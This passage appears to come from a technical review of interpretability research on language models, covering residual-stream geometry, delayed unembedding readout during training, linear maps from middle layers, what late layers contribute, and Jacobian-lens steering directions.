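2. D is the component along the directions in which the prompts differ most, once P has gone.
3. S is the component along the next most variable directions.
4. F is the remainder, which covers about 99% or more of the stream's dimensions.

The participation ratio determines how many directions go into D and S. The table gives the effective dimension of each part on the constrained prompts, and the results of an experiment, described below, on open-ended prompts. All the numbers come from the ten instruction-tuned models.

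| Part | Effective dimension | First changed token after scrambling (counting from 0) | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4.0 | 1.2 | 42% |
| S | 10.5 | 5.6 | 9% |
| F | 33–65 | 6.5 (leading directions only) | 6.5% (leading directions only) |

Like intrinsic dimension, the dimension of D hardly depends on the width of the residual stream. Across streams between 2,880 and 8,192 entries wide, its correlation with width was 0.27 (p = 0.42). Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both had a value of 4.0, although the larger model's stream is twice as wide.

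Guda calls P, D and S together the "prediction interface". He constructs D and S to be exactly perpendicular to the predicted token's direction and orders them by variance. In a later post, Guda explains that "proximity" refers only to this order, not to closeness in the usual sense. At the last layer, ignoring normalisation, D and S can't change the predicted token's logit, only its competitors' logits.

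The low dimensionality also depends on the prompts. The averages of 14 questions can span at most 13 dimensions, however many versions of each question there are. On 96 different story openings, the dimension of D averaged 13.6 across models and ranged from 5.9 in Gemma 27B to 23.4 in Mixtral 8×7B.

Further tests suggested that this increase came from the number of distinct questions, not from more complex prompts, as Guda first thought. Rephrasing the questions or adding clutter barely changed the spread, but including more distinct questions widened it, even when the total number of prompts stayed the same. In both the constrained and open-ended sets, five or six dimensions separated the broad groups, and nearly all the extra dimensions came from variation within groups. This is another reason to use the same questions when comparing lettered and open-ended answers.

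The angle between the prediction direction and the main axes of variation averaged 83.8° across layers on the constrained prompts, and 86° to 87° on the other two sets. Guda interprets this as models keeping most of their variation away from the readout so that it doesn't interfere with the prediction.

However, nearly any two unrelated directions in such a wide space are almost perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction makes an angle of about 88° with a fixed four-dimensional subspace and about 87° with a 12-dimensional one. The measured angles are about what chance would produce, or slightly smaller, so they don't show that the models actively separate the two.

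At the last layer, the angle between the prediction direction and the main axes fell to about 73° on the constrained prompts and to 81° or 82° on the others. If the main axes form a subspace, the share of the prediction direction's squared length that lies within it rises from about 1% at 83.8° to about 9% at 73°. The main differences between prompts therefore align more closely with the prediction near the output, especially when there are few possible answers, but most of the variation still has little to do with the predicted token.

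An angle that uses the difference between two answers' directions would be even more relevant, because the directions for "Yes" and "No" may share a large component that cancels when the model chooses between them.

### Disturbing each part

Guda also scrambled the coordinates within D or S while the models continued the story openings, applying a fixed random rotation at about 70% depth at every generated token. Scrambling D changed the first token on 64% of prompts, compared with 28% for S. It also often changed the kind of response. For example, Llama 8B began by offering to help and commenting on the context instead of continuing a science-fiction opening. Scrambling S usually changed the content but not the kind of text.

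Guda concludes that directions nearer the prediction affect the output sooner. The size of the disturbance could also explain the order, because D has the most variance and rotating it generally moves the vector further than rotating S does. The control rotated 12 random directions, the same number as in D, but did not match the distance the vector moves. A control with equal displacements would separate the two explanations. Guda also lists a comparison with other anchor tokens as a remaining test.

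F has little variance per direction, but the models depend heavily on it. Scrambling F once, at an early layer, changed the next-token distribution by 2.8 nats on average, whereas the same kind of disturbance to D or S changed it by at most about 0.05 nats. Halving F's length without changing its direction changed the distribution by only 0.047 nats. Guda replaced F at about 70% depth with its value from one token earlier, and the output changed within two tokens on every prompt. A direction can therefore matter for the computation even if it contributes little to the next token's logit at that layer.

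### Probes and the model's own readout during training

The unembedding itself changes during training, so a model can represent an answer before it has learned to read it out. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, split the change in a token's logit between two checkpoints into three terms:

$$\Delta\ell = \Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w,$$

where $h$ is the final-layer vector and $w$ is the token's unembedding direction. If $h$ is $(2,0)$ and $w$ is $(0,1)$, the logit is 0. If training then moves $w$ to $(1,1)$, the logit rises to 2, although the representation hasn't changed.

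One study tested subject–verb agreement with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each checkpoint, it trained a linear probe on the final-layer vector and compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own choice between the two words. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by training step 512 of 143,000, while the model's own unembedding was still at chance.

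He and colleagues also tried unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints on the step-512 vectors, and even the best performed at chance. So a slow unembedding can't be the only cause of the gap. The vectors probably also had to change before the model could express the distinction.

Cheng and colleagues found low intrinsic dimension at every layer of Pythia at this same training step, before the peak in the middle layers had fully developed. At least for grammatical number, then, linear readout did not require a fully developed peak.

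He and colleagues showed on Pythia-1B how much the unembedding's orientation matters. At training step 1,000, the model's own unembedding gave the right verb on 80% of the agreement prompts, and the unembedding from the end of training gave it on 92.5%. They then rotated the final unembedding to match the earlier one as closely as possible. This preserved all the angles and distances between the token directions, but accuracy fell to 56.6%. All three tests used the same residual-stream vectors, so the dimension of those vectors did not change.

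Only a small part of the unembedding carried the agreement signal. He et al. decomposed the unembedding into a dictionary of sparse features and used half of the prompts to find the eight that contributed most. On the other half, removing these eight features lowered accuracy from 90% to 49%, while keeping only them gave 94%. A few directions are thus enough to read out this distinction, even though the model's representations vary along many more.

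One experiment tested whether the unembedding's learning speed affects the gap between a probe and the model's own readout, using 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. The probe predicted how common the next word would be. At the normal rate and at four times that rate, the model's readout caught up with the probe by step 1,024. At a quarter of the normal rate, it caught up by step 2,048. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

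Each setting had only one run. The unembedding makes up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

The lag occurs mainly early in training. In Pythia, the unembedding reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, and the model's own readout later matched the probe on several tasks. In a fully trained model, the mismatch is therefore mainly at earlier layers.

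### Fitting a map from the middle layer

Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested how much of the mismatch at half depth a fitted map can correct. Kaplan wanted to save computation by letting a model output some tokens without running its later layers. The experiment applied different maps to the vector at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has 24 layers, and passed each result to the model's unembedding. A token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable tokens that together accounted for 90% of the probability.

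| Map applied at layer 12 | Acceptable tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3–1.4% |
| Rotation | 5–10% |
| Rotation and one scale factor | 35–47% |
| Unrestricted matrix | 61–78% |

The bare unembedding almost always fails at this layer, although a linear map can recover an acceptable token most of the time. Much of the information needed for the prediction is therefore already there, but in coordinates that the unembedding can't use.

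The large gain from a single scale factor is surprising, because the final normalisation should cancel any uniform change in length. It makes sense if the map also adds a constant vector, as Kaplan's usual readout does. The scale factor, 10.4 for this layer, would then set how large the prompt-specific part is relative to that vector.

Rotation alone was far from enough. The unrestricted matrix barely changed the length of a typical direction but shrank a minority of directions by a factor of up to 50. If later layers similarly shrink high-variance directions, making the prediction readable would also lower the estimated dimension.

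However, the matrix isn't direct evidence of what those layers do. Kaplan trained it to reproduce the model's tokens, and suppressing irrelevant variation helps with that even if the model never removes that variation. The rotation came from a standard method that brings two sets of vectors as close together as possible. This different objective may explain part of the rotation's disadvantage.

Replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised the share of acceptable tokens from 63.8% to only 64.5%. Kaplan concludes that the remaining information isn't available at this depth. That is plausible, but the network reached 95% on its training data, so overfitting may also have limited its performance on new text.

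Which map is useful also depends on the type of text. A matrix trained on prose gave acceptable tokens 66% of the time on prose but only 17% on code, while one trained on prose, code and information extraction worked almost as well on each as a matrix specialised for it. This fits the earlier suggestion that the tuned lens didn't beat the plain lens on science questions because it was trained on general text.

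Kaplan's arithmetic results show a limit to what can be read at half depth. Three larger models answered all 60 word problems correctly when they ran every layer. When they were allowed to stop at half depth for any token that the fitted readout gave a probability above 0.7, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 10 correctly, Qwen2.5-7B answered 12 and Llama-3.1-8B answered 28. On this kind of problem, 87% of the tokens that Qwen2.5-7B output from half depth were acceptable, but most tokens in an answer are predictable wording and only a few carry the result.

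Later layers therefore seem to do some of the calculation as well as change the format. But the scores may overstate how much is missing at half depth, because one wrong token becomes part of the context and can cause errors in later ones.

### What the second half of the layers contributes

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studies how Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models use their layers. Most of the main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems. The first measurement was the length of each layer's update divided by the length of the residual stream it was added to. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

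The updates changed direction at the same depth. They tended to point against the existing vector in much of the first half, which would partly erase its contents, and along it in the second half, which would strengthen features already present.

They then skipped one layer at a time, passing the stream on unchanged, and measured how the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on these updates, while skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect on them but still affected the next-token prediction. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. Most late layers therefore seem to contribute separately to the prediction at the current position.

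The logit lens's output distribution moved closer to the model's final distribution from about the same depth, and its five most likely tokens increasingly matched the model's. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

This conclusion fits the idea that an answer forms in the middle layers and that later layers prepare it for output, but the lens alone can't establish this. The lens would improve in the same way whether later layers were rotating an existing answer into the directions the unembedding reads or still computing which token to predict.

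Another experiment provides better evidence about when the last position has the information it needs. Researchers replaced one token's vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average. On a simple arithmetic problem, this changed the answer probabilities when done in the first half of the network but had little effect in the second half. Later positions had apparently collected what they needed from the prompt by the middle of the network, though they may have collected only the numbers and not yet calculated the result.

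In at least some cases, the second half of the layers does more than refine a prediction. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that OLMo 7B Instruct settled on an answer letter around layer 24 of 32, and Kaplan's arithmetic results are easier to explain if some answers aren't ready at half depth. Refinement probably describes these layers well when the text is predictable or the answer only needs converting into the right token, but less completely when the model still has to calculate the answer.

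Csordás and colleagues didn't measure intrinsic dimension. If late updates strengthen a few existing features much more than others, as in the fourth row of the first table, the estimated dimension can fall as a by-product of making the prediction stronger.

Their results also support comparing models by relative depth. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors at each layer of Qwen2.5-14B from those at each layer of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar processing over more layers.

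### Middle-layer directions that steer the output

A direction can influence a later answer without matching the unembedding at its own layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such directions in Claude, the model family developed by the AI company Anthropic. They measured how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ affects the final-layer vector, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

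$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

The "Jacobian lens" multiplies a middle-layer vector by $J_\ell$ before applying the final normalisation and unembedding. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged. The two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers and diverged in earlier ones, as expected if the later layers change how the model represents a concept.

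In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". The researchers then split their vectors for whole concepts into a part made from the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%. The first part is expected to have some advantage because the method selects directions by their average effect on the output, but the difference shows how poorly variance predicts influence on an answer.

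The directions also affected intermediate steps. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model answers how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, the lens stopped showing intermediate concepts and showed the next output token instead. This is consistent with a late change of format, which could happen without a fall in the total dimension.

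When Anthropic removed the most active of these directions throughout the text, Claude still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. Multiple-choice answers can therefore reach the output without them, so the late changes on those questions may not be typical of how a model reads out the result of longer reasoning.
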